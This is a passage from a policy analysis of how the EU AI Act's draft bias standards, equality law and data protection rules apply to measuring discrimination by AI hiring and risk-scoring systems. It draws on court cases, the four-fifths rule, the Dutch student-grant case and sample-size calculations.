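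The weakest point is the choice of metric. Suppose two companies sell the hiring tool in the example, and both set a tolerance of five points. One worries about overlooking qualified people, so it compares true-positive rates, finds no gap and passes. The other worries about excluding group B from jobs, so it compares selection rates, finds a gap of 21 points and fails. Each can reasonably justify its choice. This is hard to reconcile with the Commission's criterion that a standard should leave no room for arbitrary choices, unless the standard sets strict requirements for what counts as a good justification.

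A provider could also choose the metric on which its tool does well. *Are fairness metric scores enough to assess discrimination biases in machine learning?* (2023) warns that it is easy to optimise a single metric and claim fairness while ignoring what the other metrics measure. The study used three metrics to examine gender bias in models that predict people's professions from texts about them. When the researchers removed gendered words or replaced them with neutral ones, the scores changed in surprising ways that sometimes seemed incompatible. Requiring a provider to publish its results on the metrics it rejected would make selective reporting much harder, and would add little work once the provider had run the tests.

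A hiring tool's output is its shortlist, and the outcome is who gets an interview or a job. A provider can test the shortlist before it sells the tool, but the outcome depends on recruiters at another company, who had strong preferences of their own in the JRC's experiment. It is therefore understandable that the drafters recommend outcome tests rather than require them. But this leaves a gap, because the Act aims to protect applicants, who are affected by the outcome.

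Napolitano's main objections are about who sees the provider's choices. The provider gives the bias profile to the authorities on request, so a rejected applicant has no right to learn in advance which metric the provider chose or what gap it considered acceptable. Most providers of Annex III systems also assess their own compliance, so no outsider has to examine the justification before the system goes on sale. An authority can examine it afterwards, but probably will only if something prompts it to.

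### Bias "unwanted by" whom?

According to CEN-CENELEC's published scope, the draft covers bias "unwanted by the AI Provider and AI Deployer according to their specification". Read literally, this suggests that a hiring tool's preference for younger people falls outside the standard if neither the company that sells the tool nor the employer that uses it objects, even if applicants do. The JRC had criticised international standards for a similar focus on organisations.

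Every useful system treats people differently. A CV-sorting tool, for example, is supposed to favour qualified applicants, so standards writers need a term for the differences a system shouldn't produce. Smith (2023), in *Operationalising AI bias standards*, notes that the ISO/IEC technical report on bias uses "unwanted bias" and places it in the context of fairness. A specification from Danish Standards leaves it to the reader to decide which biases are wanted, unwanted or neutral, taking account of the law and of personal values. Leaving this decision to the reader is harmless in a document meant to inform people, but much riskier in one that gives a company a presumption of conformity with the law.

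Defenders of the draft can point out that its scope "includes" unwanted bias, so it isn't limited to unwanted bias. The scope also contains the words "in the context of the AI Act", which bring in the consequences listed in Article 10(2). And because the draft requires providers to start from Article 21 of the Charter, a provider that has to consider age can't leave it out by saying that it doesn't regard age bias as unwanted.

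This is probably the better reading, but the drafters could remove the doubt by defining the relevant bias as any that is likely to have the effects listed in Article 10(2), whether or not the provider and deployer want it. The provider could still choose a metric, but not which harms count. National bodies can ask for this change during the enquiry.

### Systems that write text

The four metrics compare a system's decisions with correct answers. A system that uses a large language model to write a paragraph about each applicant may produce no yes-or-no decision, and there is no single correct paragraph, so testers have to compare something else.

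Many measures of bias use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions designed to reveal stereotypes. *COMPL-AI Framework* (2024), a test suite for language models based on the AI Act, uses three benchmarks for bias in how a model represents different groups and two for discriminatory behaviour in concrete applications. Benchmarks are cheap and easy to repeat, which should appeal to a standards committee, but a model's answers may have little to do with how it behaves in real use.

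In *Bias in Language Models* (2025), Kristian Lum, Jacy Reese Anthis and colleagues compared three standard measures of bias about gender and occupation with matching tests they built from realistic tasks: writing bedtime stories, describing imaginary users of a product, and producing exercises for people learning English. The standard measures had no significant correlation with the realistic ones. Using them to choose the least biased model for a real task would have worked no better than picking at random.

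Testing with paired CVs comes closer to the real use. The tester gives the system the same CV repeatedly, changing only the name or another sign of the applicant's group, and compares the scores. Jiafu An, Difang Huang and colleagues did this with about 361,000 randomised CVs and five language models in *Measuring gender and racial biases in large language models* (2025). The models scored women higher than men with similar qualifications, but scored black men lower. They estimated that these differences could change an applicant's chance of being hired by about one to three percentage points. A provider that compared only women with men would have missed the disadvantage to black men, so a bias profile needs to include combinations of characteristics, such as sex and race.

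The result can also depend on the text that accompanies the CV. Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks, in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025), found that telling a model not to discriminate removed the bias in a simple test. When they added realistic details, such as the company's name, a description of its culture and an instruction to accept only the best 10% of candidates, the models favoured black candidates over white candidates and women over men. Interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points. The models also inferred candidates' backgrounds from details such as the college they had attended, so removing names would not have solved the problem.

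The two studies disagree about whether black men are at a disadvantage. They used different models and instructions, and newer models have since replaced most of those they tested, so neither gives a reliable estimate of bias in a tool on sale today. But they show that a provider should test the complete tool with the instructions used in practice, and retest it after changing the instructions or the underlying model.

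Giving the same answer for every group is also sometimes wrong. Angelina Wang, Michelle Phan and colleagues point out in *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (2025) that the US military draft applies to men and not to women, so a model that treats the sexes alike on this subject is wrong. They tested ten models on 16,000 questions and found that common methods of reducing bias can make models worse at recognising when a difference matters. A recruitment tool that ignores disability altogether could similarly fail to mention that an applicant has asked for an accessible interview room.

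In *The Impossibility of Fair LLMs* (2025), Anthis, Lum and colleagues go further and argue that no one can certify a general-purpose language model as fair, because people use it for too many purposes and about too many groups. The argument is persuasive for the model itself but much less so for a high-risk system, which the AI Act judges against its intended purpose. A provider that sells a tool only for sorting CVs doesn't have to show that the underlying model is fair in other uses. If the tool produces a shortlist, the four metrics apply again. If it only writes summaries, the provider can use paired CVs and ask recruiters who don't know the applicants' groups to decide from each summary whom they would interview. That test is slow and expensive, and the recruiters may have biases of their own. A second language model could judge the summaries faster, but the provider would first have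 to test that model for bias too.

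## Can equality law supply the pass mark?

The draft bias standard lets providers choose their own metric and tolerance. Equality law is a possible source for both, since courts have decided for decades when a difference between groups is unlawful. *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment* (2026) notes that the choice of measure falls to providers, standards and, ultimately, the interpretation of equality law. But "fairness" has no clear legal meaning, according to a paper by Peter Davis and Sebastian Schwemer whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Davis & Schwemer on Fairness in EU AI Law* (2026).

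### The steps of a discrimination case

Direct discrimination means treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic, for example by refusing to hire women. EU law allows it only in narrow circumstances. *Price discrimination, algorithmic decision-making, and European non-discrimination law* (2025) gives the example of a women's clothing brand that recruits only women as models.

Indirect discrimination occurs when a rule looks neutral but puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage. The idea came from the US Supreme Court, which held in 1971 that employers could not use job requirements that excluded black applicants and had nothing to do with performance, even if the employers meant no harm. Most complaints about AI would probably allege indirect discrimination, because few CV-sorting tools contain an instruction about sex or ethnic origin.

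A case of indirect discrimination has three steps:

1. The claimant identifies a neutral rule or practice, such as a tool that marks down gaps in employment.
2. The claimant shows that it puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage compared with people in a similar situation. Women, for instance, may have more gaps because they more often take leave to care for children.
3. The employer then has to justify the practice by showing that it has a legitimate aim and that the means are appropriate and necessary. The practice fails if something less harmful would have worked as well.

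The third step was decisive in *Villar Laiz* (2019), in which the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, ruled on a Spanish pension rule. Spain based pensions on past wages, which already gave part-time workers less, and then usually reduced them again because the person had worked part-time. About 75% of part-time workers were women. The Court accepted the aim of linking pensions to contributions, but held that the second reduction went further than necessary because the first already achieved that aim, a conclusion it could reach without a threshold.

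Protection also varies by characteristic and sector. *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2020) explains that the EU's equality directives cover ethnic origin in employment, education, welfare, goods and services, but cover age, disability, religion and sexual orientation only in employment. A CV-sorting tool that disadvantages older people may therefore breach the directives, but a credit-scoring tool that disadvantages them does not. National law may go further.

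### Why there is no European threshold

The Court of Justice had a good opportunity to set a number in a British case from the 1990s. The UK protected employees against unfair dismissal only after two years in a job. Nicole Seymour-Smith and Laura Perez, who had lost their jobs after about 15 months, argued that fewer women than men could meet this condition. In 1985, 77.4% of men and 68.9% of women met it.

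The Court of Justice (1999) explained how to compare the figures but did not say how large a gap was too large. It held that the best approach was to compare the proportions of men who could and could not meet the condition with the corresponding proportions of women. National courts had to assess how large the disparity was and how long it had lasted.

British judges then disagreed about figures that both sides accepted. One court had found the gap less than "considerable", and a higher court had found it considerable because it persisted for years. The House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, ended the case with *Secretary of State For Employment, Ex Parte Seymour Smith and Another* (2000). The judges held by three to two that the gap was large and lasting enough to need a justification. Lord Nicholls, who wrote the leading opinion, placed the figures "in borderline country". The government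 still won, because the majority accepted that the government could reasonably have expected the rule to encourage hiring.

Later judgments have not set a more precise threshold. Wachter and colleagues collected the phrases the Court of Justice uses, such as "far more" and "considerably more". They found only a few cases with percentages, in which women made up between 80% and 89% of the people a rule harmed. An adviser to the Court once suggested that 60% would probably be too low. These figures are examples of what was or wasn't enough in individual cases, and the Court has since ruled that a disadvantage doesn't have to be serious or obvious to count.

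Claimants don't always need statistics either. When a German state gave preference to job applicants who had done military service, the Court found it self-evident that this disadvantaged women, since only men had to serve.

### Why fairness cannot be automated

Wachter and colleagues argue that legislators deliberately set no threshold, writing the directives in general terms so that judges could take account of the type of harm, the size of the group and the history of its treatment. Lawyers distinguish between a rule, which fixes the answer in advance, and a "standard" in the legal sense, which states a principle for judges to apply. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) places the ban on indirect discrimination closer to a standard.

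Even a provider that knew the right percentage would have trouble writing these judgments into software, because it would first have to know whom to compare. The Court of Justice rejected figures about part-time workers in Berlin because the disputed rule applied to all of Germany, while a German court accepted figures for Bavaria because the rule in its case applied only there. A provider that sells one tool across Europe would have to decide whether the relevant group is one employer's applicants, a country's workforce or something in between.

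It would also have to identify which information stands in for a protected characteristic. In a Danish case about extra identity checks for borrowers, the Court refused to presume that someone's country of birth reveals their ethnic origin. A Swedish court was more willing to link a language requirement to ethnic origin, though it found the requirement justified.

Wachter and colleagues acknowledge that this flexibility can let a company choose whichever metric makes its system look best. Automated discrimination is also harder to notice, because a rejected applicant can't see how the tool treated everyone else. They therefore want courts to receive the same statistic in every case, while leaving judges to decide what it means.

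Their proposal, conditional demographic disparity, starts from two shares. D is the protected group's share of the people who lose out, and A is its share of the people who benefit. There is a disparity if D is greater than A. In the hiring example from the previous section, group B makes up 760 of the 1,310 rejected applicants (D = 58%) and 240 of the 690 selected (A = 35%).

The conditional version makes the same comparison among people who share a relevant attribute, R:

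D<sub>R</sub> > A<sub>R</sub>

If R is being qualified, the disparity disappears. Group B makes up 29% of the qualified people the tool rejects and 29% of the qualified people it selects. Among unqualified people, both shares are 62%.

Wachter and colleagues illustrate the method with graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley, in the 1970s. The table uses their figures for six departments.

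| Department | Men admitted | Women admitted | Women's share of rejections minus their share of admissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 62% | 82% | −9.1 points |
| B | 60% | 68% | −1.4 |
| C | 37% | 34% | +2.9 |
| D | 33% | 35% | −2.0 |
| E | 28% | 24% | +4.5 |
| F | 6% | 7% | −4.7 |
| All six together | 44% | 30% | +13.6 |

Women did better than men in four of the six departments. They did much worse overall because more of them applied to departments that rejected most applicants.

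Somebody still has to choose R. A judge might accept comparing applicants to English with other applicants to English, but would probably refuse to compare only people with uninterrupted careers if the complaint was that the tool penalised career breaks. Trying every possible attribute doesn't remove the need to choose, because some disparities would then appear by chance. The statistic therefore measures the size of a gap but does not determine whether the tool passes or fails.

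It does improve on asking whether most of the people harmed belong to the protected group, as courts have often done. Suppose a company with 100 white and 10 black employees makes a decision that harms all 10 black employees and 10 white ones. Black employees are only half of those harmed, not a majority, even though the decision harmed all of them and only a tenth of their white colleagues. The majority test worked well enough in the early cases about women, who are half the population, but it gives small minorities very little protection.

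### The American four-fifths rule

US regulators did choose a number in 1978, when four federal agencies adopted common guidelines on how employers select staff. Under their four-fifths rule, an employer divides each group's selection rate by the highest group's rate. The agencies would generally treat a result below 80% as evidence of "adverse impact", the American counterpart of a particular disadvantage. The employer could still defend its selection method by showing that it was related to the job.

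The hiring tool selects 45% of group A and 24% of group B. Group B's rate is 53% of group A's (24 ÷ 45), so the tool fails by a wide margin. To pass with group A's rate unchanged, it would have to select 360 people from group B instead of 240.

The agencies meant the rule to direct their attention to serious differences, and the guidelines allow for exceptions. An employer that selects 5 of 10 men and 3 of 10 women fails with a ratio of 60%, but would pass with 80% if it selected one more woman, so the result means little with so few people. An employer that selects 50% of 10,000 men and 41% of 10,000 women passes with 82%, although the gap is very unlikely to be due to chance. Under the guidelines, a smaller difference can still count if it is significant both statistically and in practice.

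The rule would also give odd results in the two European cases, which the table compares with the hiring tool. For the Spanish case, it counts full-time work as the good outcome. This is a simplification, because the pension rule did not harm every part-time worker.

| | UK dismissal rule, 1985 (men / women) | Spanish pension rule, 2017 (men / women) | Hiring tool (A / B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good outcome | 77.4% / 68.9% | 92.6% / 75.6% | 45% / 24% |
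| Four-fifths ratio | 89% | 82% | 53% |
| Bad outcome | 22.6% / 31.1% | 7.4% / 24.4% | 55% / 76% |
| How many times likelier a bad outcome is for the second group | 1.4 | 3.3 | 1.4 |
| Second group's share of all bad outcomes | 47% | 75% | 58% |

Both European rules would pass the American test, yet three Law Lords thought the first needed a justification, and the second failed because it had none. The hiring tool has by far the worst four-fifths ratio, but the Spanish rule looks worst on the other two comparisons. A standard that adopted "80%" would therefore also have to specify what the 80% is a percentage of.

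The rule has lost much of its official backing. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give low priority to cases based on unequal effects, and the agency that enforces employment discrimination law then decided to close such complaints. But Congress wrote this kind of claim into the Civil Rights Act in 1991, and a presidential order can't repeal a statute, so applicants can still sue. New York City uses the same ratio in its bias audits of hiring tools but sets no pass mark.

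### Facebook's job advertisements

Two recent decisions about Facebook show how equality bodies apply the European test to an algorithm. On 18 February 2025 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights found that Meta had indirectly discriminated by sex in the way it showed job advertisements to Dutch users. The Clara Wichmann Foundation, a Dutch women's rights group, had brought the complaint with Global Witness, according to MediaLaws' *Impact of Meta’s policy changes on gender-based discrimination in its advertising model*. The French equality regulator reached the same conclusion in October 2025, but neither decision binds a court.

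The practice was neutral on its face, but the French figures of 93% and 6% showed a clear disadvantage. If equal numbers of men and women could have seen the advertisements, women were about 13 times as likely as men to see one for a preschool teacher, and men were about 16 times as likely as women to see one for a mechanic. The four-fifths ratios would then be roughly 8% and 6%, so low that no plausible threshold would have changed the result.

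The main dispute was about justification. Meta's comparison with advertising in a sports magazine is strongest as an argument about usefulness, namely that an algorithm ignoring people's interests would serve neither employers, who pay for applicants, nor users, who dislike irrelevant advertisements.

The Dutch institute was not persuaded. Dotto (2025), in *Facebook enables gender discrimination in job ads, European human rights body rules*, reported that the institute found the algorithm reinforced stereotypes by showing "typically female professions" mainly to women, and that Meta should have monitored and adjusted it. The magazine comparison is also weak, because people who buy a sports magazine know what they have chosen, whereas a woman on Facebook can't tell that she has missed an advertisement for a mechanic's job. Missing a job advertisement also matters more than missing one for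 running shoes.

Meta had already agreed to adjust a similar system in the United States. After the Justice Department sued it over housing advertisements, Meta accepted numerical targets in January 2023. By the end of that year, for 91.7% of the housing advertisements covered, men's and women's shares of the people who saw the advertisement had to be within 10% of their shares of the eligible audience. The agreement makes it harder to argue in Europe that a less discriminatory system would not work. It also shows that a numerical limit is feasible when the parties write it for one system and have data on how that system behaves.

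The AI Act lists systems for targeting job advertisements among its high-risk uses. A standard that required providers to measure who sees each type of vacancy would have exposed these gaps without a pass mark. A pass mark would matter more in a case like Seymour-Smith's, where sensible judges disagreed.

### May a standard settle questions of rights?

The case for putting numbers in the standard is mainly about certainty. A small company can't hire lawyers to predict what a judge would think of a nine-point gap, and an inspector with hundreds of systems to check needs a quick way to find the worst. A fixed limit also stops providers from choosing a lenient one, which matters because most of them will assess their own systems. The American agencies took this view in 1978, and the Commission's demand for objectively verifiable criteria is consistent with it. DIGITALEUROPE, which represents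 technology companies, has pressed for harmonised standards as a source of legal certainty, but companies can want certainty about which tests to run without wanting a fixed limit on the result.

Any single limit will be too strict for some systems and too lenient for others. It also becomes a target that providers can meet without addressing the bias in their systems. The provider of the hiring tool, for example, could reach 80% just by adding 120 people from group B at random.

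A second view is that the standard should prescribe a procedure and leave the value judgment to the provider, who knows the system and its users. The draft bias standard broadly does this, and the JRC's experts expected something similar for accuracy. The enquiry draft of the quality management standard, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025), took the same approach to fundamental rights. Providers could check their measures by consulting affected people or their representatives, testing in real conditions, asking independent experts for a review, or consulting the public bodies that enforce rights. The draft offered these as options, so a provider could leave some out.

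ANEC, the consumer body, is closest to this view because it supports that standard. In February 2026 it held a webinar with the EU's Fundamental Rights Agency on the agency's study of high-risk AI, which drew on interviews with providers, deployers and experts. ETUC summarised the study as showing that an approach based on fundamental rights is feasible and supports innovation. In taking these positions, neither organisation accepted that a provider's own judgment should be final.

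A procedure can still be demanding without a formula. In *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI*, Mantelero (2026) advises EU-funded researchers on assessing risks to fundamental rights. The Commission published the note, but it is not official EU guidance. Rijo (2026) explains in *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing* that the method rates likelihood and severity on four levels for each right separately and doesn't average the results. A provider therefore can't offset serious discrimination with good results on privacy.

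The third view is that lawmakers and courts should decide questions of rights, because voters can remove lawmakers and claimants can appeal against judges' rulings. The members of JTC 21 are unelected, and most of the public can't read their working drafts. The European Ombudsman's call for more openness is therefore most pressing where a draft would settle how much inequality is acceptable. In line with this view, the Ada Lovelace Institute objects to delegating political decisions, and Wachter and colleagues insist that judges should interpret the statistics. Equinet's guide helps equality bodies investigate discrimination by AI systems, which would make little sense if meeting a standard settled whether a system discriminates.

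But courts usually act after the harm, and only if someone sues. Providers must decide before the sale whether their systems are good enough, so leaving the question to courts means providers answer it first. *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment* points out that people can assess indirect discrimination in advance, and the directives support this by covering practices that "would put" a group at a disadvantage.

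Johann Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt have proposed combining these views in standards that set minimum requirements for testing, documentation and public reporting. The people affected could then take part in the hard choices, and providers would have less freedom to make them alone. This seems the most promising approach for bias. A standard could require every provider to report selection rates, error rates and conditional disparities in the same format, and to explain any gap beyond a stated figure. As in the original American guidelines, exceeding the figure would trigger an investigation but not decide the outcome. The standard could also adopt the most useful part of the European test and require providers to look for an equally effective system with a smaller gap.

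Even a strict numerical threshold would settle only part of the legal question, because meeting the standard creates a presumption of conformity with the AI Act but not with the equality directives. An employer whose CV-sorting tool fully met the standard could still lose a discrimination case brought by a rejected applicant.

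## How can bias be measured when group membership is unknown or groups are small?

A provider can compare how a system treats two groups only if it knows who belongs to each. An employer usually knows its applicants' ages but seldom records their ethnic origin or religion, and EU data protection law restricts its use of such information. Even with this information, a provider may have data on too few people from a small group to tell bias from chance.

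A provider still needs data on people's ethnic origin even if its system doesn't use it. *Using sensitive data to de-bias AI systems* (van Bekkum, 2024) explains that a postcode, for example, can act as a proxy for ethnic origin, and that the provider can check this only by comparing postcodes with people's actual origins.

### What the law allows

Article 9 of the GDPR, the EU's general data protection law, bans in principle the use of "special categories" of personal data, such as data on health, religion or ethnic origin. The EU's equality directives protect six characteristics, four of which are also special categories: disability, religion or belief, racial or ethnic origin, and sexual orientation. Age and sex are not, so a provider can test for sex bias under the ordinary data protection rules but needs an exception to test for ethnic bias.

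One exception is explicit consent, but consent has to be free, and a job applicant may not feel free to refuse. Another exception covers matters of substantial public interest, but only where EU or national law provides for it, and van Bekkum knew of no national law that did so for bias testing.

The AI Act filled this gap. Its original Article 10(5) let providers of high-risk systems use special categories of data where "strictly necessary" to detect and correct bias, on six conditions:

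- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job.
- The provider limits re-use of the data and protects them with up-to-date security, including pseudonyms.
- Only authorised people bound by confidentiality have access, and the provider documents that access.
- No other party receives or sees the data.
- The provider deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
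- The provider records why it needed the data and why other data would not have worked.

In November 2025 the Commission proposed moving these rules to a new Article 4a, loosening the test and letting many more organisations rely on them. Two EU data protection authorities, the EDPS and the EDPB (the board on which national data protection authorities sit), responded in *EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 1/2026* (2026). EU legislators settled the matter in July 2026 with *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026).

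| Text | Providers of high-risk systems | Deployers, and providers of other AI systems and models |
|---|---|---|
| Original Article 10(5) | Strictly necessary | Not covered |
| Commission proposal, November 2025 | Necessary | Necessary and proportionate |
| Data protection authorities' advice, January 2026 | Strictly necessary | Strictly necessary, and only if the bias could do sufficiently serious harm |
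| Final Article 4a, July 2026 | Strictly necessary | Strictly necessary, for bias likely to affect health or safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination |

The authorities accepted the wider scope in principle. They acknowledged that using sensitive data creates risks for the people in a dataset, but also that undetected bias may harm more people once a system is on sale. They asked legislators for examples, and the final preamble gives the example of tools that score applications for public permits or licences. The final article keeps all six conditions and doesn't oblige the newly covered organisations to test for bias. Providers of high-risk systems may rely on the article before the high-risk requirements apply, so that they can prepare.

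None of these texts explains how to tell whether a test is "strictly necessary", and the dataset standard may not either. In June 2025 Davenport said that his working group was leaving out Article 10(5) for now, partly because such phrases are hard to standardise and partly because the paragraph sets out a conditional permission rather than a requirement. A provider could therefore follow the whole standard and still have to decide for itself whether it may ask applicants about their religion.

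The duty to delete the data is also hard to reconcile with the Commission's wish for tests that others can repeat. An inspector may find the results a year later but not the records behind them, and a provider that updates its system may have to collect the data again.

### Asking people, or guessing

The first condition requires a provider to consider other data before it collects sensitive data. The paired CVs described earlier can be made without any real applicant's details. But they show only how a system reacts to the signals the tester changes, and real groups may also differ in their schools, addresses and careers.

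A provider can ask volunteers to state their origin, religion or disability, but the people who answer may differ from those who don't. Suppose a hiring tool rejects 25% of qualified minority applicants and 20% of other qualified applicants. If the rejected minority applicants are half as likely to answer as the selected ones, the provider will measure a rejection rate of only 14% for the minority. If everyone else answers at the same rate whatever the result, their measured rate will still be 20%, and the tool will seem to favour the minority when it actually disadvantages them. Asking before the decision avoids this error, but some applicants will suspect that their answers count against them.

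A second method is to infer the group from a name or address. Suppose 60% of people with a certain surname belong to group B, and members of group B are twice as likely as others to live in a certain district. For someone with that surname who lives there, the odds rise from 60:40 to 120:40, which is a 75% chance of belonging to group B. (This assumes that, within each group, surname and district are unrelated.)

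Wrong guesses about group membership usually make the gap between groups look smaller. Suppose the true miss rates are 25% for group B and 20% for group A. If 80% of the people assigned to B and 95% of those assigned to A belong there, the measured rates will be 24% and about 20.3%, a gap of less than four points instead of five. But if the system reacts to surnames themselves, people with the most recognisable surnames will fare worst, and the method may exaggerate the gap for the group as a whole.

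Guessing people's group membership may not avoid the legal problem either. The Court of Justice ruled in 2022 that Article 9 also covers information that indirectly reveals a sensitive fact, as a spouse's name can reveal sexual orientation. A provider that infers people's ethnic origin is therefore probably using special-category data. It also needs data on some people's actual ethnic origin to check its guesses.

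A trusted third party can keep the sensitive data away from the provider. The provider sends its system's decisions to a body that already holds records of people's origins. That body matches the decisions to the records and returns only the rates for each group. People whom it can't match, such as recent arrivals, drop out of the comparison. The provider also has to accept the body's categories, and it can't look at individual cases to find out what went wrong.

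It matters legally who passes the data to whom. A provider that collects ethnic data under Article 4a and passes them to an auditor seems to break the condition that no other party may see them. An auditor working under the provider's instructions might not count as another party, but the article doesn't define the term. Fewer legal difficulties arise if the third party already holds the data lawfully and never hands them over.

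### Student grants in the Netherlands

The fourth method is to use official statistics, which eventually settled a dispute about DUO, the Dutch agency that pays student grants. Students who live away from their parents receive more money, and between 2012 and 2023 DUO used a risk score to decide whose address to check. The score involved no machine learning and was higher for vocational students, younger students and those who lived near their parents. According to DataGuidance, a legal information service, the Dutch data protection authority found that DUO had based these factors on "experience and common sense".

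Investigators at first had no data on students' origins and relied on surnames and assessments, according to Erasmus Magazine's *Discrimination by DUO even worse than thought* (2024). Surnames may have been an unusually good guide in this case. Erasmus Magazine's *Government apologises for discrimination by DUO in fraud detection* reports that by 2010 DUO staff were known to pick mainly vocational students with surnames that didn't sound Dutch.

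The consultancy PwC tried using migration statistics by postcode, but could not establish with certainty that DUO had treated similar cases alike. Another weakness, van Bekkum points out, is that published postcode figures describe everyone in an area, and the students who receive a grant may be quite different from their neighbours.

In May 2024 Statistics Netherlands, the national statistics office, supplied tables about the students themselves. DUO had sent it the records, so it acted as a trusted third party as well as a source of statistics. It returned figures on 1,401 groups of students, rounded to the nearest ten, and withheld results for groups of fewer than ten. The table shows the findings for 2014 from *Addendum Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024), a report by the Dutch non-profit Algorithm Audit. "Non-European background" means that the student or at least one parent was born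 outside Europe.

| Students in 2014 | Number | Share with a non-European background |
|---|---|---|
| Received the grant | 248,650 | 22.0% |
| Rated high risk | 42,800 | 36.0% |
| Selected for a check | 2,810 | 63.2% |
| Home visit found no misuse | 1,570 | 45.5% |
| Home visit found misuse | 1,240 | 86.3% |

Students with a non-European background were 2.0 times as likely as students of Dutch origin to get a high-risk rating. DUO's staff, who made the final choice by hand, selected them 6.2 times as often. These students were also 3.0 times as likely to have a home visit that found nothing wrong.

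The last row doesn't show that these students misused the grant more often, because DUO could find misuse only among students it checked, and it checked these students far more. DUO had also checked a random sample of students, but Algorithm Audit judged it too small for a fair comparison. The statistics therefore showed whom DUO suspected and visited, but not how often it missed misuse in each group.

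The figures for 2019 show how missing data can hide a gap. Among students who got a risk rating, the published counts imply that 48% of those with a non-European background were rated high risk, compared with 34% of everyone else. But DUO recorded the risk as "unknown" when it had no address for a student's parents, and about 71% of the 11,260 students in that category had a non-European background. With that category included, students with a non-European background were only 0.9 times as likely to get a high-risk rating, which made it look as if the bias had gone.

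Rounding makes the smallest figures unreliable. In 2019 DUO selected 40 students from the "unknown" category, of whom 30 (75%) had a non-European background. Because both counts are rounded to the nearest ten, the true share could be from about 57% to 97%. The tables also count students as Dutch if their grandparents migrated but their parents were born in the Netherlands, so any bias against them does not show up.

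### Looking for bias without any group data

Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm*, tested whether software could have found the problem without knowing anyone's origin. Their program repeatedly splits people into clusters to find ones that the system treats differently. It then checks the differences on records it has set aside, to avoid mistaking chance for bias.

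The program sorted 214,599 students from 2014 into three clusters. In the worst-treated cluster, DUO had rated 50% of students as high risk, compared with 19% and 3% in the other two. The researchers then estimated from the official statistics that 41%, 17% and 10% of students in these clusters, respectively, had a non-European background.

This would have been useful only as a warning. The program used the same three characteristics as DUO's score, so it was bound to find that vocational students living near their parents got high ratings. Only the official statistics linked those students with migration. The estimates also imply that about two-thirds of the students with a non-European background were outside the worst-treated cluster. Holstege and colleagues say that the tool cannot establish discrimination and should be a starting point for human experts.

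### How many people a test needs

DUO's random sample was too small, and most providers will have the same difficulty with small groups. Suppose a provider wants to know whether its system misses 25% of the qualified people in one group and 20% in another. By convention, a test should raise a false alarm no more than 5% of the time when there is no difference (5% significance) and detect a real difference 80% of the time (80% power). If p₁ and p₂ are the two miss rates, the number of positive cases needed in each group, here qualified people, is roughly:

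n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the chosen significance level and power. With miss rates of 20% and 25%, n is about 1,090. If the group makes up 2% of the population and one person in ten is a positive case, only one record in 500 is a positive case from the group, so the provider needs about 545,000 records.

| Miss rates to tell apart | Positive cases per group | Records needed for a 2% group |
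|---|---|---|
| 20% and 22% | 6,500 | 3.3 million |
| 20% and 25% | 1,090 | 545,000 |
| 20% and 30% | 290 | 145,000 |
| 20% and 40% | 80 | 40,000 |

Halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of people needed, because the gap is squared in the formula. The table somewhat overstates the number of records needed because it assumes equal numbers of positive cases in both groups. A random sample would contain 49 times as many from the majority, which would make the majority's estimate more precise and reduce the 545,000 records to about 300,000, still more than most small firms have.

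The provider could collect far less data by oversampling the minority until the sample includes 1,090 of its qualified members, but it would first have to know who belongs to the minority.

### Older migrant women

Testing for bias against people with a combination of traits requires even more data. If half of the people in the 2% group are women, and one in five of those women is over 55, then women over 55 from that group make up 0.2% of the population. By the same calculation, the provider would need 5.45 million records, roughly the population of Ireland.

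There are also many combinations to test, since two sexes, four age bands and five origins make 40 groups. If a provider tests each group at 5% significance and there is no bias, it should expect two false alarms. It can require stronger evidence from each test, as Holstege and colleagues did, but with 40 tests the usual correction roughly doubles the number of positive cases needed per group, from 1,090 to 2,300.

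Testing only broad groups can also hide bias against smaller groups within them. In the Dutch data for 2014, students born outside Europe made up 9.5% of grant recipients and 11.0% of those in the highest risk category. Students born in the Netherlands to a parent from outside Europe made up 12.5% of recipients but 32.5% of that category. A single figure for "non-European background" averages the two groups and so understates how overrepresented the second group is.

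Statistical models can estimate results for a small combined group, such as older migrant women, by using data from larger ones, such as all women and all older people. This works if the disadvantages linked to each characteristic roughly add up. But if a system treats older migrant women badly in a way that doesn't affect other women or other older people, the model will tend to underestimate the problem.

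### What a standard can ask of a small firm

The July 2026 regulation lets providers scale their quality management to their size, but it doesn't allow small ones to offer less protection. This is reasonable, because a rejected applicant is no better off if the tool's maker is small. A standard therefore can't simply exempt small firms from testing for bias, but it also can't sensibly require half a million records from them.

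The draft bias standard makes this problem worse by requiring providers to show that a gap between groups is within their tolerance. A provider would need roughly 1,100 positive cases per group to show that two miss rates of about 20% differ by less than five points, even if the system treated both groups identically. Applying the rule literally to every small group would keep most small firms off the market.

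Any firm can report how uncertain its result is. If a tool misses 5 of 20 qualified minority applicants, the measured miss rate is 25%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 11% to 47%. A standard could require firms to report this range, along with the smallest gap between groups that the test would probably have detected.

Where a group is too small for a useful comparison, the standard could require other evidence. The firm could test the system with paired CVs that combine the relevant traits, such as a foreign name and an early graduation date, and have someone review each wrong decision about a member of the group. It could do this only for those of the 40 combinations that its risk assessment gives it reason to worry about.

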